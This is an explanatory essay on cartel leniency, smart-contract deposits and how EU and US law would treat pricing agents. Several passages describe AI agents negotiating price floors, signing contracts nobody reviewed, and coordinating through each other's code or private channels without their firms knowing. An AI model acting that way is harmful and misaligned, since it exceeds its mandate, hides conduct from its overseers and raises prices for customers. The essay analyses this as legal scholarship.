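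A cartel could add a clause under which any member that confesses loses its deposit. In the example, a deposit of 20 would be enough to deter a confession if the others were certain to find out. If they had only a 10% chance of finding out before the deposit was returned, it would have to be 200. A rumour would not be enough to trigger the clause, because the contract needs either evidence that its code can check or a person whom all the members trust to decide.

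Published decisions could provide that evidence, because they normally name the company that received immunity. The members would have to leave their money in the account for years, however. The Commission raided the truck makers in 2011 and published its decision in 2016. If the wait is five years, the account pays no interest and the firms could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the deposit has to be about 32. Tying it up costs each firm about 12, more than a third of the 30 it expects from the cartel. Such a clause would be possible but expensive, and it would cost less if the deposit earned interest. Authorities that publish the names of successful applicants should consider that cartels could use the names as evidence.

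### Evidence that leniency works

Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so researchers have to infer whether leniency reduces their number. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, uses a model of how cartels form and end. If a leniency programme improves detection, discoveries should rise soon after it starts. If it also discourages new cartels, discoveries should later fall because fewer cartels remain to be found. Miller examined every US cartel charge over 20 years that included the 1993 reform, and found a pattern consistent with both effects. The test can't fully separate the effects of leniency from those of other enforcement changes at about the same time. Research on the European programme has been less conclusive.

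The duration of discovered cartels is another clue to whether a programme works, but it is easy to misread. An effective programme may immediately break up the least stable cartels, leaving authorities to discover the more stable ones. The average duration of discovered cartels then rises at first, even though collusion is becoming harder.

Marx and Zhou found about one merger or joint venture a year for every 40 cartels before the EU leniency programme began in 1996. The rate more than doubled between 1996 and 2008, then fell below its original level after the Commission began offering discounts for late confessions. Some firms may have merged because leniency had made it too risky to keep colluding as separate companies, but merger rates also change for many other reasons.

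Leniency can even help a cartel by lowering the fines its members expect if they are caught. Suppose the two firms agree to keep quiet until an investigation begins and then both rush to confess. Each has an even chance of being first, so its expected fine falls from 200 to 100. A programme that also rewards confessions after an investigation has begun must therefore deter cartel members more than the lower expected fines encourage them.

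Laboratory experiments can measure that fear directly. In *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues let volunteers form cartels under different rules. When the first to report got immunity, large fines strongly deterred cartels, even with no risk of outside detection. Distrust seemed to be the main reason, as in the example where each firm suspects the other will confess. Without leniency, the chance of detection mattered more. An earlier version, *Trust, Salience and Deterrence* (2010), also found that volunteers were more cautious after paying large fines.

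The same team's *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* reports that fines without leniency led to fewer cartels but higher cartel prices. Prices were higher because members reported partners who had undercut them, accepting a fine themselves to get revenge, so the authority was in effect enforcing the cartel's agreement. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. When the experimenters also paid people for reporting, volunteers reported cartels systematically and prices finally fell.

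These experiments suggest that bonds threaten deterrence only if they restore trust between cartel members, and a bond on prices only partly does this. But laboratory volunteers don't risk prison or their careers, so the size of the effects may be quite different in real firms.

In the United States, the first member to confess tends to be the cartel's leader, while in the EU it tends to be a repeat offender, according to research by Catarina Marvão that FREE Policy Briefs summarises. A leader probably has the most evidence to offer, and a repeat offender already knows what it is like to be fined.

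### Why fewer firms may confess

The European Commission received 46 leniency applications in 2014, 32 in 2015 and 24 in 2016, according to figures Schrepel cites. He also reports a decline in the United States. These figures are a decade old, so they are weak evidence of the present level, but the possible reasons for the fall remain relevant.

The growth of damages claims is one thing that can discourage firms from confessing. A 2014 EU directive made it easier for customers to sue, and a company's confession helps their case. In the one-round example, let X be the damages each firm must pay if the cartel is exposed. A quiet confession is then worth 50 − X, and silence is worth 30 − 0.1X, so silence pays better once X exceeds about 22. Immunity from fines can't change that on its own, which is why the United States also limits the damages that a cooperative applicant has to pay.

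If a company in an international cartel confesses in Brussels, it may also have to confess to a dozen other authorities, each with its own rules and queue. Applications could also have fallen because there were fewer cartels, which would be a success, or because members had become better at hiding them. The number of applications alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Schrepel's case for fewer confessions

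Schrepel argued in 2019 that blockchains would further reduce leniency applications. In his view, cartel members need to know that staying in is more profitable than leaving and to trust one another not to report the cartel, and a blockchain could help with both. In *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law*, he writes that smart contracts turn collusion into a cooperative game, one in which players can make binding agreements.

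Members would see more of each other's conduct through the ledger, while outsiders would see less. A public ledger identifies its users by strings of characters instead of names, and a recorded payment need not reveal what it was for. A private ledger can be hidden altogether. Its organiser could also let each member see only part of the records, so that no member has enough evidence to qualify for leniency. And if code replaces meetings and emails, investigators have fewer of them to find.

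Members who feared discovery could also use one of Schrepel's exit contracts instead of confessing, and another contract could delete the cartel's private records on demand. Schrepel doesn't think fewer confessions would necessarily be a problem, since the cartel ends either way. But if it dissolves quietly, its members keep their profits and can start again. He also predicts that firms with little fear of detection would raise their prices further.

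### Records, prices and people

The example with fines shows a gap in the argument about cooperative games. A smart contract can bind members to a promise about prices, but they still decide separately whether to confess. The contract doesn't bind that choice unless it can detect a confession, which is difficult for the reasons above.

Members also need to be able to read Schrepel's hidden records to check the terms. Nobody can delete the records from a public ledger, and if the ledger is private, members can delete their own copies but can't be sure that everyone else has. Schrepel says that a copy in another member's hands could put the rest in great danger, and a firm that thinks it may need leniency has good reason to keep one.

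Pseudonyms on a ledger protect firms less than they seem to. Investigators who raid a firm may find the private key to its account, which links the firm to its ledger entries. Companies such as Chainalysis also help police trace payments, although Schrepel is unsure whether they or the designers of more secretive ledgers will eventually prevail.

Glad believes that software generally makes collusion easier to prove. Automated bids, changes to a program's settings and questions to a language model all leave records, so the paper trail "multiplies". Glad is right that there is more evidence, but the logs may not be clear, and firms may not keep them for long enough.

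Encryption also can't hide high prices from the people who pay them. Schrepel accepts that an effective cartel will leave traces in the market and that a blockchain can't prevent complaints, raids or whistleblowing. But it might hide the prices that companies charge each other, which are often harder to observe than prices in a shop.

Two sales directors can fix a price by themselves, but a shared pricing tool also needs engineers, data scientists, product managers and account managers. Glad expects that any of them could be the first to report the cartel. The deposit belongs to the firm, so an engineer who reports the cartel loses none of it and might collect a reward. The firm could try to hold its staff to secrecy, but it would then have to explain to more people why the secrecy is needed.

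This argument is weaker if AI agents arrange the cartel themselves. If Alder's and Birch's agents negotiate a price floor and write the contract without telling anyone, there may be logs but no human insider to report the scheme. Idowu and colleagues suggest offering leniency to the agents, so that the first to report a scheme avoids a penalty.

A bond also creates evidence that ordinary cartels try to avoid leaving. A contract that takes $15,000 from any firm selling a bicycle below $1,000 comes close to being a written agreement to fix prices. Each firm that signs it gives the other the proof needed for a successful leniency application. The account holder and the programmer could also become witnesses. If the members obscure the condition to protect themselves, they make their promises harder to check.

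Given these answers, Schrepel's case is strongest for a small cartel on a private ledger, with secret prices between companies and few people involved. A cartel that needs many staff or sells to the public at posted prices gains less protection. It would often do better without a bond, particularly if its members can already see and match each other's prices.

### Checking the tools before somebody else does

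In 2026 the Justice Department advised companies to look for such arrangements themselves. In a speech in May, Glad told them to find out which pricing and purchasing tools they use, what data go in and where the results go, to document whether a tool pools competitors' confidential data, and to train the staff who work with it. He warned that many companies check their AI systems for privacy, security and bias but not for whether they help competitors coordinate. In his view, managers aren't excused because they followed a model's recommendation or because their lawyers approved the tool.

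He also described two races to report to the Division. Companies compete with one another for leniency, and insiders can compete with their own company for a whistleblower reward. A firm that could once spend several weeks deciding whether to report itself may now find that an employee has reported first, which may affect the leniency it can still obtain. In September, Morrison Foerster reports, Glad urged companies to ask for a marker at the first sign of wrongdoing instead of completing an internal investigation first.

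The advice is about pricing tools, but a company whose AI agents can sign contracts could also apply it to the agents' deposits and promises. If Alder's lawyers find a price floor in one of those contracts, Birch's lawyers can find the same clause in their own copy, and only the first company to call can get the marker.

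## When the law finds an agreement between competitors

A place in the leniency queue helps a firm only if it has broken the law, and charging the same high price as a rival doesn't break it. A US prosecutor or plaintiff has to prove an agreement, while in the EU a concerted practice is enough. Courts developed both tests in cases about people who met, wrote letters or sent messages. The tests take some work to apply to programs that sign contracts or read each other's code.

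### Contact and independence in EU law

The EU's Court of Justice first defined a concerted practice in *Dyestuffs* (1972). Dye makers had raised their prices three times between 1964 and 1967, by similar percentages and at about the same time. The Court ruled that parallel prices alone do not prove coordination, but can be strong evidence of it if they don't fit normal market conditions. The dye makers had announced some of the increases in advance, which in the Court's view removed their uncertainty about one another's plans.

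In *Suiker Unie* (1975), a case about sugar producers, the Court explained that the definition rests on the principle that each firm must decide its policy independently. A firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or will probably do, but it may not contact them, even indirectly, to influence their conduct or reveal its own plans. Ramos Zaga (2026), in *Colusión algorítmica autónoma bajo el artículo 101 TFUE*, concludes that the law mainly protects how firms reach their decisions, and only secondarily the resulting price.

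*Wood Pulp II* (1993) limited the use of parallel prices as proof of coordination. Pulp producers had announced their prices to customers each quarter, at similar times and similar levels. The Court held that parallel conduct proves coordination only if nothing else plausibly explains it. Here, customers had wanted to know prices early, and the structure of the market could explain the similar timing and prices. The Court added that the announcements did not reduce producers' uncertainty about each other, because a producer announcing its price could not be sure what the others would do.

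An authority's task becomes much easier once it has proved contact. In principle, it must also show that the firms then acted on the market and that the contact influenced them. In *Anic* and *Hüls*, two 1999 judgments about a cartel in the plastic polypropylene, the Court presumed this influence for firms that coordinate and stay in the market, unless they prove that they did not use what they learned. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), Dutch mobile operators had met once and discussed paying their dealers less. The Court ruled that one meeting can be enough for the presumption to apply.

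*Eturas* (2016) extended these rules to a shared computer system. The administrator of a Lithuanian travel booking platform sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the software to make larger discounts harder to offer. The Court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice, but that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. An agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself, reporting the cap to the authorities, or showing that it regularly gave larger discounts. An objection sent to the administrator could count as public distancing, because an agency might not know who else had received the message.

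### Parallel conduct and plus factors in US law

*Interstate Circuit* (1939) is the closest American counterpart to *Eturas*. The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, and each letter named all eight as recipients. He asked them to stop cheaper cinemas from charging less than 25 cents for major films in the evening or showing them in double features. The distributors largely complied, although nobody proved that they had discussed it with each other. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each distributor knew that "concerted action was contemplated and invited" and took part. A distributor that imposed the restrictions alone would also have risked losing business to the others.

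In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), a cinema in suburban Baltimore wanted to show films on their first release, but every distributor refused. The distributors said each had its own commercial reasons to prefer cinemas in the city centre, and the jury found no conspiracy. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Parallel conduct does not establish an agreement, even if each firm knows what the others are doing.

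Two later decisions made such cases harder for plaintiffs. In *Matsushita* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese competitors of conspiring for two decades to drive them out of the market with low prices. The Supreme Court required evidence that tended to exclude the possibility of independent action. It doubted that firms would lose money for so long with so little assurance of recovering it. In *Twombly* (2007), customers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Court dismissed the case because the complaint described little more than parallel conduct. Plaintiffs must therefore have facts that suggest an agreement before they can demand the defendants' internal documents.

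Courts call such additional facts plus factors. Common examples are a motive to conspire, conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same, and signs of communication. The first two are weak evidence in a market with few sellers, because firms there have a motive to keep prices high and depend on one another's restraint even if they collude only tacitly. Ramos Zaga writes that, in practice, American courts look for plus factors only in human communication. The text-message case shows how much the stage of a case matters. Judge Posner's court let the complaint go forward in 2010 but ruled for the phone companies in 2015, because the evidence fitted tacit collusion too well to prove an agreement.

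### Two agents sign a price contract

If the managers of Alder and Birch tell their agents to set up the $1,000 price floor, both US and EU law will find an agreement. The contract states the price, and the deposits show that both firms accepted it. Using code doesn't change this. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) describes two earlier cases involving pricing software that authorities treated as ordinary price fixing. In one, poster sellers on Amazon's US marketplace agreed on prices and then wrote code to make their pricing software follow the agreement. In the other, two British sellers used repricing software to avoid undercutting each other.

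In those cases, people agreed first and then programmed the software. With a smart contract, the code can be the agreement. Alder's agent could put the contract on a ledger, and Birch's agent could accept by paying its deposit, without either agent sending a message. If a court could find a conspiracy in the distributors' response to a letter, it should have little difficulty finding one when a firm deposits $15,000 a week under such a contract.

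The case is harder if the managers told their agents only to maximise profit, and the agents came up with the price floor themselves. The contract would still exist, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows two programs to form one even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. The act was written for ordinary commerce, and no court seems to have used it to find a conspiracy. But a firm that relies on its agent's contracts for batteries would have trouble denying responsibility for the agent's contract on prices.

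### Two programs that cooperate on a match

Even if the firms sign nothing, they are probably engaging in a concerted practice under EU law if each submits a version of CliqueBot that charges $1,000 when the other program's text is identical to its own and $800 otherwise. When Alder shows Birch the program that will set Alder's price, it reveals what it has decided to do, which *Suiker Unie* forbids. One exchange can be enough under *T-Mobile Netherlands*, and under *Anic* the authority can presume that the firms used what they learned. The exchange also removes the uncertainty that the pulp producers still had, because Alder's program charges $1,000 only after checking that Birch's program will do the same.

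The argument that the firms have an agreement is also strong under US law. In *Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court looked for "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Here each firm makes its restraint depend on the other's, and the programs cooperate only if both have adopted the same rule.

Alder could reply that it wrote its program alone, promised nothing and only read code that Birch had made available. But two engineers working separately would almost never write the same program down to the variable names, so the programs probably have a common source, and the firms would have to explain why both used it. They might have an innocent explanation, for example that the program came from a standard library and most firms used it for deliveries. It would be harder to find an innocent reason for making prices depend on whether the programs match.

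DupocBot would not leave this evidence, because two differently written programs can cooperate if each proves that the other will. A court would have to ask how each firm obtained the other's code and why it made its price depend on that code. No court seems to have decided a case about either kind of program.

### A published program and a rival that adapts

Suppose instead that only Alder publishes its pricing program, which charges $1,000 until a rival undercuts it and $800 from then on. Birch's agent reads the code, works out that undercutting would not pay, and charges $1,000.

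In the United States, this looks like lawful parallel conduct. Birch has promised nothing, and matching Alder's price is its most profitable response to a program that is already running. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit*, by contrast, risked losing business unless the others joined in. Alder faces more legal risk than Birch because the Federal Trade Commission has used its separate power over unfair methods of competition against firms that invited a competitor to collude, even when the competitor didn't accept. Most of those cases ended in settlements, so courts have said little about how far the power reaches.

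The answer in the EU is less clear. Alder could rely on *Wood Pulp II*, where the Court did not treat public price announcements as unlawful contact. But customers can use a price list to plan their purchases, whereas a threat to answer price cuts is mainly useful to competitors. Birch can also see from Alder's program how Alder will respond to any price Birch might choose, and the pulp producers' announcements did not include that information.

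Giacalone (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, argues that a firm may be taking part in a concerted practice if it knowingly uses software that signals price increases to competitors. In her view, even a firm that only receives such signals and adjusts its prices may have to distance itself publicly. That would leave firms little right to adapt to competitors, since any seller that follows a public price increase could come under suspicion. Birch's position would be worse if it published a similar program in reply, because the two firms would then have made matching conditional promises. Courts have more experience with the price-matching promises that sellers have long made to customers.

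### Two agents that learn high prices without contact

In the last case, Alder and Birch buy their agents from different suppliers and tell them to maximise profit. The agents see only public prices, and after some months both charge $1,000. This is lawful today in both the United States and the EU, provided there was no contact. Neither firm has committed to anything, and the agents could plausibly have arrived at the same price by learning from public prices, without coordinating.

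Ramos Zaga argues that better investigation could not close this gap, because the law requires a conscious decision to coordinate and in this case there is none to find. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) describes this sort of coordination by generative AI as hypothetical so far, but says that profit-maximising agents might reach a coordinated outcome on their own.

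Some scholars think existing law could be stretched to cover algorithmic coordination without contact between firms. Giacalone cites Luca Calzolari's argument that firms using pricing algorithms do more than adapt to the market, because they help create the conditions in which their algorithms can collude. Barbora Jedličková suggests that the artificial character of such coordination might take the place of contact. Ramos Zaga replies that a firm does not contact a competitor by installing software that tracks public prices. His reply fits the cases better. If both firms knowingly chose the same supplier because its agents keep prices high, the situation would be closer to the disputes over shared pricing software. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the EU has not yet issued an infringement decision on algorithmic pricing, although the Commission has several investigations open.

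### When an agent's act counts as its firm's

A firm can't escape liability by showing that an employee fixed the price. The law is less strict about outside contractors. In *VM Remonts* (2016), three companies bid to supply food to schools in the Latvian town of Jūrmala. One of them had hired an outside firm to help with its bid, and a subcontractor used that bid to prepare the other two, setting the prices about 5% apart. The Court of Justice held that an independent contractor's acts count as the client's in three situations:

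- The client directed or controlled the contractor.
- The client knew of the anticompetitive plan and meant to contribute to it.
- The client could reasonably have foreseen the plan and accepted the risk.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines compare an algorithm to an employee or consultant who works under the firm's direction or control, so the firm is liable for what the algorithm does. Giacalone accepts this result for simple algorithms, though she would call them tools because an employee under EU law must be a person who receives pay. She thinks the law probably can't attribute a self-learning algorithm's conduct to the firm, because the algorithm develops its own strategy and doesn't act under the firm's direction.

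On that view, a firm could reduce its risk of liability by supervising its agent less. The view also treats control as all or nothing. Alder may not know how its agent chooses a price, but it sets the agent's goal, decides which prices and contracts the agent may use, and can switch it off. Under *VM Remonts*, a firm may also be liable for conduct it did not control if it could have foreseen that conduct. After Anthropic's experiment, a firm that gives its pricing agent a private channel to competitors would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the agents agreeing on minimum prices. A firm whose delivery agent unexpectedly negotiated a price floor would have a better defence, at least the first time it happened.

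The OECD recommends a similar approach. Authorities would look beyond intent to how the firm designed and supervised its algorithm, and would ask whether it could reasonably have predicted or prevented the algorithm's behaviour. This leaves open how much a firm must do. Alder could not realistically test its agent against every program it might meet, but it could easily forbid the agent to sign contracts about Alder's own selling prices.

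American law holds a company responsible for what its agents do within the scope of their jobs, even when they disobey instructions. In *Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local association. His superiors had told him not to take part in the boycott, but an appeals court upheld the company's conviction.

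The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. A firm therefore can't argue that its software exceeded its authority, as it might with a human agent. But software can't make a conscious commitment either. If nobody at Alder knew of the price floor, a court would have to decide whether the contract is enough to establish an agreement or whether some person must have understood it. Civil liability seems plausible based on either the contract or the knowledge of the people who set up the agent. A prison sentence would require proof that a person knowingly joined the conspiracy, which would protect managers who did not know about it.

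The same uncertainty affects the *Eturas* test. If a platform's message about prices reaches only Alder's AI agent, it is unclear whether Alder knows about it. A court might compare the agent to a mailroom and assume that the firm knows what arrives there. Alder would then need its agent to object to such messages and pass them on to someone who can report them.

### The evidence each case leaves

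The four cases leave very different evidence. The table shows what an investigator might find and how the law would probably treat it.

| What the agents do | Possible evidence | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a contract on price | Terms, deposits and payments | Agreement | Agreement |
| Read each other's code and cooperate on a match | Both programs and a record of the exchange | Probably a concerted practice | Probably an agreement, but untested |
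| Adapt to one firm's published program | The program and the rival's prices | Disputed | Probably lawful, but perhaps an invitation to collude |
| Learn high prices without contact | Prices and training records | Lawful at present | Lawful at present |

A verifiable commitment can therefore be better evidence of agreement than any record of tacit learning. Under *Matsushita*, plaintiffs need evidence that tends to exclude independent action, and high prices rarely meet that standard. The price-floor contract meets it almost by itself, because a firm acting independently would have no reason to sign it. Training records are much harder to interpret. They may show an agent trying a low price, earning less and going back to a high one, but an agent would also do this if it were simply learning that it had set its price too low.

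The contract is useful as evidence only if someone can find it. The shops that buy from Alder and Birch see two firms charging $1,000. If the contract is on a private ledger, the shops can allege little more than parallel prices, and a court may dismiss their complaint under *Twombly* before they can demand the contract. An antitrust authority can raid a firm on reasonable suspicion or receive the contract from a leniency applicant. The shops would sue after the authority had found the contract.

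Someone also has to be able to read the terms. A judge can follow CliqueBot's code with an expert's help, but a contract could refer to the price floor by a code word or store only a digital fingerprint of its terms. The OECD's G7 study reports that the French and German authorities also worry about software that encrypts messages between competitors or varies prices slightly to make a cartel look competitive. The firms or their agents must still be able to read the terms themselves, however. The G7 study also notes that auditing an algorithm can give authorities a new type of evidence.

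Firms that understand this may avoid binding promises if they can keep prices high without them. The evidence would therefore be most useful against cartels that need such promises. It also shows only that the firms agreed, not that the agreement was unlawful. The delivery deposits leave equally good records, and whether that agreement is lawful depends on how it affects customers.

### What the French authority and the OECD expect

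In July 2026, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published an opinion on AI agents, *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026). Several companies had warned it that agents might collude, but thought this risk would arise only if agents began setting prices for sellers and negotiating them for buyers. One concern was that prices might align tacitly if online shops all used the same few agents. The opinion also cites *AI and collusion* (2026), a blog post from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which raises the possibility that advanced agents told to maximise profit could learn to coordinate without any firm intending it.

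The French authority concluded that agents still play too limited a role for algorithmic cartels to form, because agents can't yet negotiate or act independently for a buyer. This reasonably describes consumer shopping in France, where agents recommended products but could not yet complete purchases. It is less convincing for business purchasing, where Walmart already uses agents to negotiate with suppliers. The opinion itself mentions an Anthropic test marketplace in which agents acted for both buyers and sellers. The authority recommends applying existing rules fully and turning first to guidelines if agents create new problems.

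The OECD's G7 study finds that authorities have brought only a few cases about pricing algorithms, mostly under established theories such as price fixing and information exchange. The OECD's note on downstream markets distinguishes algorithms that carry out a cartel's agreement, a common supplier that coordinates its customers, and algorithms that learn to coordinate by themselves. Agents that sign a price contract on their own don't fit neatly into these categories, because the terms are as explicit as a cartel's even though nobody at the firms has conspired.

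### A ban on certain pricing algorithms

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed making some pricing algorithms illegal, whether or not the firms had agreed on anything, in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). He reasoned that courts look for communication because they can't observe a manager's strategy. A program's strategy is in its code, so an expert can read it or feed the program different market conditions and see how it responds. The law could then prohibit the strategy itself, such as a rule that rewards a rival for keeping its price high and punishes it for cutting the price.

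To identify which rules to forbid, Harrington suggested simulating markets in which learning algorithms sometimes collude and sometimes compete, then looking for features that appear only when they collude. He did not offer a finished list, and researchers would also have to test whether banning those features lowers prices and what useful behaviour a ban would prevent.

A ban of this kind would cover Alder's published threat, which current US law might allow. It could also cover agents that learn to punish price cuts without contacting each other. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that prices can stay high even when neither seller's code contains a threat. Competing sellers match part of a rival's price cut, as in Tran and Yu's market, so a ban on responding would forbid ordinary competition. The law would need a threshold, and the right one would differ between markets.

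AI agents based on language models are even harder to check, because their strategy is not written down in any one place. Testing an agent can replace reading its code, as Harrington intended, but small changes in the instructions can change the prices such agents charge. A firm could also submit a different version that would pass the test. The ban would be easiest to apply to short programs with explicit conditions, which are also the easiest for rivals to verify.

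### A presumption based on technical evidence

Ramos Zaga would keep Article 101 as it is and change who has to prove what. An authority could presume unlawful coordination if it established three technical plus factors:

- Prices stayed well above the competitive level for longer than ordinary adjustments could explain.
- The firms responded to outside shocks, such as a change in costs, at the same time and to a similar degree.
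- No other economic explanation was plausible.

Ramos Zaga points to the study of German petrol stations, where margins began to rise about a year after pricing software became widespread, as a model for measuring the first factor. Once the authority had established all three factors, the firms could rebut the presumption by proving that they had built in effective safeguards. A firm would need audited evidence that it had restricted the algorithm's goal, tested its reaction to forced price cuts, or monitored it for signs of coordination. Showing that nobody had told the algorithm to collude would not be enough. One proposed safeguard penalises the algorithm for earning more than it would in a single round of competition.

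The presumption would help authorities because the firms hold the code and training records. It would also reward firms for testing agents before using them. Ramos Zaga compares it to the presumption in *Anic*, which likewise puts the burden on the party better placed to produce the evidence.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because in *Anic* the authority first had to prove that the firms had been in contact, and only then did the Court presume that the contact affected their conduct. Ramos Zaga's presumption applies when there has been no contact, yet Ramos Zaga also argues that the coordination required by law does not exist in such cases. Presuming coordination would change what the law prohibits, even if the text of Article 101 stayed the same. Firms could challenge that change in court, since the Court accepted in *Hüls* that the presumption of innocence applies in competition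 cases that can lead to fines.

The second factor could also flag firms that are competing independently. If the cost of aluminium rises by $50 per bicycle, Alder and Birch will both want to charge more whether they compete or collude. With automatic pricing, they may raise their prices within the same second. Ramos Zaga expects competing firms to respond separately and at different speeds, but this fits human managers better than it fits two fast programs using the same data feed.

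Whether the presumption applies would therefore depend mostly on the requirement that no other explanation is plausible, which is close to the *Wood Pulp II* test. If independent learning counts as a plausible explanation, the presumption would almost never apply to the agents it was designed for, but if it doesn't, firms could be liable for high prices that their agents reached without any coordination between the firms.

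The presumption would be easier to defend if authorities first had to prove some link between the agents. They could show, for example, that the agents had exchanged pricing code or put money into the same contract, and the firms would then have to prove that this had not affected their prices. *Anic* may already allow this narrower presumption.

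## How the law has treated earlier promises and tools for setting prices

Shops promised to match competitors' prices long before they had pricing software. They make this promise to customers, not rivals, and it is usually lawful. But it can discourage price cuts, so economists call it a facilitating practice, meaning conduct that makes collusion easier without itself fixing a price. Advance notice of price increases and shared pricing tools can have the same effect. The decisions on these practices are the closest precedents for a pricing program that a firm publishes for its rivals to read.

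### How a generous promise can keep prices high

*Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination* (Salop, working paper 1982, book chapter 1986) begins with a penalty that works like a bond. Each firm signs a contract to pay an outsider if it charges less than a certain high price while its rival does not. If the payment is large enough, neither firm gains by cutting its price alone, even though the firms have signed nothing with each other.

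A promise to customers can do the same. Suppose Alder and Birch have no deposits, and Alder promises the shops to match any lower price for a similar bicycle. Before the promise, Birch could raise its weekly profit from $20,000 to $24,000 if it alone cut its price from $1,000 to $800. Now the shops can claim the $800 price from Alder too, so each firm sells 60 bicycles and Birch earns only $12,000. If Birch makes the same promise, Alder has no reason to cut its price either, and the shops keep paying $1,000.

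The promise also makes it safer to raise a price. If both firms charge $800 and Alder alone moves to $1,000, Alder normally sells nothing until Birch follows, and Birch profits from every week it waits. With the promise, the shops keep buying from Alder at $800, so Alder loses nothing by going first and Birch gains nothing by waiting.

A most-favoured-customer clause promises a buyer the lowest price that the seller gives anyone. In one version, the seller refunds the difference if its price later falls. Suppose Alder has promised this to the shops that bought 50 bicycles last week. Dropping to $800 would cost it $10,000 in refunds, so undercutting Birch would earn $14,000, less than the $20,000 from keeping the price high. Refunds on just over 20 bicycles would be enough to remove the incentive to undercut.

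This clause also makes it expensive for Alder to respond to a price cut by Birch, which can put Alder at a disadvantage, but both firms may still gain. In one of Salop's examples, the firm that offers the clause earns 80 and its rival earns 130, compared with 70 each without it. Cooper (1986), in *Most-Favored-Customer Pricing and Tacit Collusion*, shows more generally that at least one of two competing firms will choose to offer such a clause.

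Other versions make secret discounts harder. If Alder must give all its current customers the same price, it can't quietly offer a discount to one shop. A "meet or release" clause lets the seller either match a rival's offer or free the customer from the contract. To use the clause, the customer has to report the offer, so the seller learns about discounts that Stigler expected rivals to hide. *Dynamic duopoly with best-price clauses* (Schnitzer, 1994) finds, in a model of durable goods, that meet-or-release clauses can harm competition more than most-favoured-customer clauses.

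### Why customers accept these promises

Each shop gains from its own protection, while other shops bear most of the resulting increase in prices. A shop therefore has little reason to refuse the clause, even if all the shops would be better off without it. Salop adds that courts will enforce the promise and that customers will look for lower prices at their own expense. The sellers get both enforcement and monitoring without arranging either with each other.

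The clauses also have competitive uses. They insure a buyer against paying more than others, and let it buy before it has finished comparing prices. A small shop, for example, may want assurance that a large chain isn't getting a better deal. A seller with low costs can use a matching promise to advertise its low prices. Matching can also lower prices for customers who shop around and raise them for those who don't. Salop therefore recommends judging the clauses case by case.

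Evidence on whether these practices raise prices is mixed. Salop reports a laboratory experiment by David Grether and Charles Plott in which most-favoured-customer clauses, public prices and advance notice of increases together raised prices significantly. They ran too few sessions to measure the effect of each practice separately. James Hess and Eitan Gerstner found that supermarket prices became more uniform and somewhat higher after stores began matching one another's prices. But Sridhar Moorthy and Ralph Winter found that Canadian retailers' use of price-matching promises was generally consistent with the idea that stores use them to advertise low prices.

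The economist Fiona Scott Morton studied a US law that, from 1991, required drug makers to give Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, the benefit of their lowest prices. The prices of brand-name drugs that competed with generics rose by about 4% on average, while those of patented drugs did not rise significantly. Because the law imposed this requirement, sellers' reasons for offering such a clause can't explain the increase. But Medicaid is an unusually large buyer, so a clause in an ordinary contract may have a much smaller effect.

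### The Ethyl case

The FTC tried to apply this theory to the four American makers of lead additives, which stop petrol engines from knocking. Salop had worked on the case. The two largest producers, Ethyl and Du Pont, promised each customer that no other customer would pay less, and announced price increases a few days earlier than the 30 days' notice their contracts required. All four quoted prices that included delivery, which made the prices easier to compare.

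The FTC did not allege an agreement. Its theory, as Pertschuk (1983) explained in *Opinion of the Commission*, was that practices each firm had adopted independently had together reduced competition. The FTC ordered Ethyl and Du Pont to stop using the clauses and giving the extra notice. It relied on its power over unfair methods of competition, which reaches further than the Sherman Act.

In *du Pont v. FTC* (1984), a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order. It held that if there is not even a tacit agreement, the FTC must show some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason. Ethyl had adopted the practices when it was the only producer, so it had no rival to coordinate with. It used its most-favoured-customer clause to assure small refiners that larger ones such as Texaco would not get a lower price. The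 court also wanted firms to be able to tell in advance what was lawful, but the FTC had allowed 30 days' notice and forbidden a few days more.

The court also found too little evidence that the practices had weakened competition. Nalco, one of the smaller producers, sold more than 80% of its additives at a discount. Ethyl and Du Pont competed through free equipment and services, which were hard for rivals to value. One judge agreed that the evidence was too weak but would have left open whether the FTC could ban such practices in a stronger case.

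Customers, the press and competitors could read the price notices. A producer could withdraw an increase before it took effect, as Du Pont did in 1977 after Ethyl announced a smaller one. But refiners used the notices to plan their purchases, and rivals would have learned of the new prices within hours anyway. The court therefore did not treat a producer's ability to withdraw a notice as a reason to forbid the notices.

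### Airline fares that were not yet for sale

In December 1992, the Justice Department sued eight US airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which they owned and used to distribute their fares. An airline could file a future fare with a "first ticket date", when sales would begin, or add a "last ticket date" to a fare it planned to withdraw. It could change either date at any time. According to the department's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994), the airlines used these dates to negotiate.

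One airline would file a higher fare that would start in a few weeks. Other airlines could accept by filing the same fare and date, or propose something else. They kept postponing the date until everyone agreed. No airline lost customers in the meantime, because the higher fare was not yet on sale. Codes attached to the fares showed which routes an airline wanted to treat as a package.

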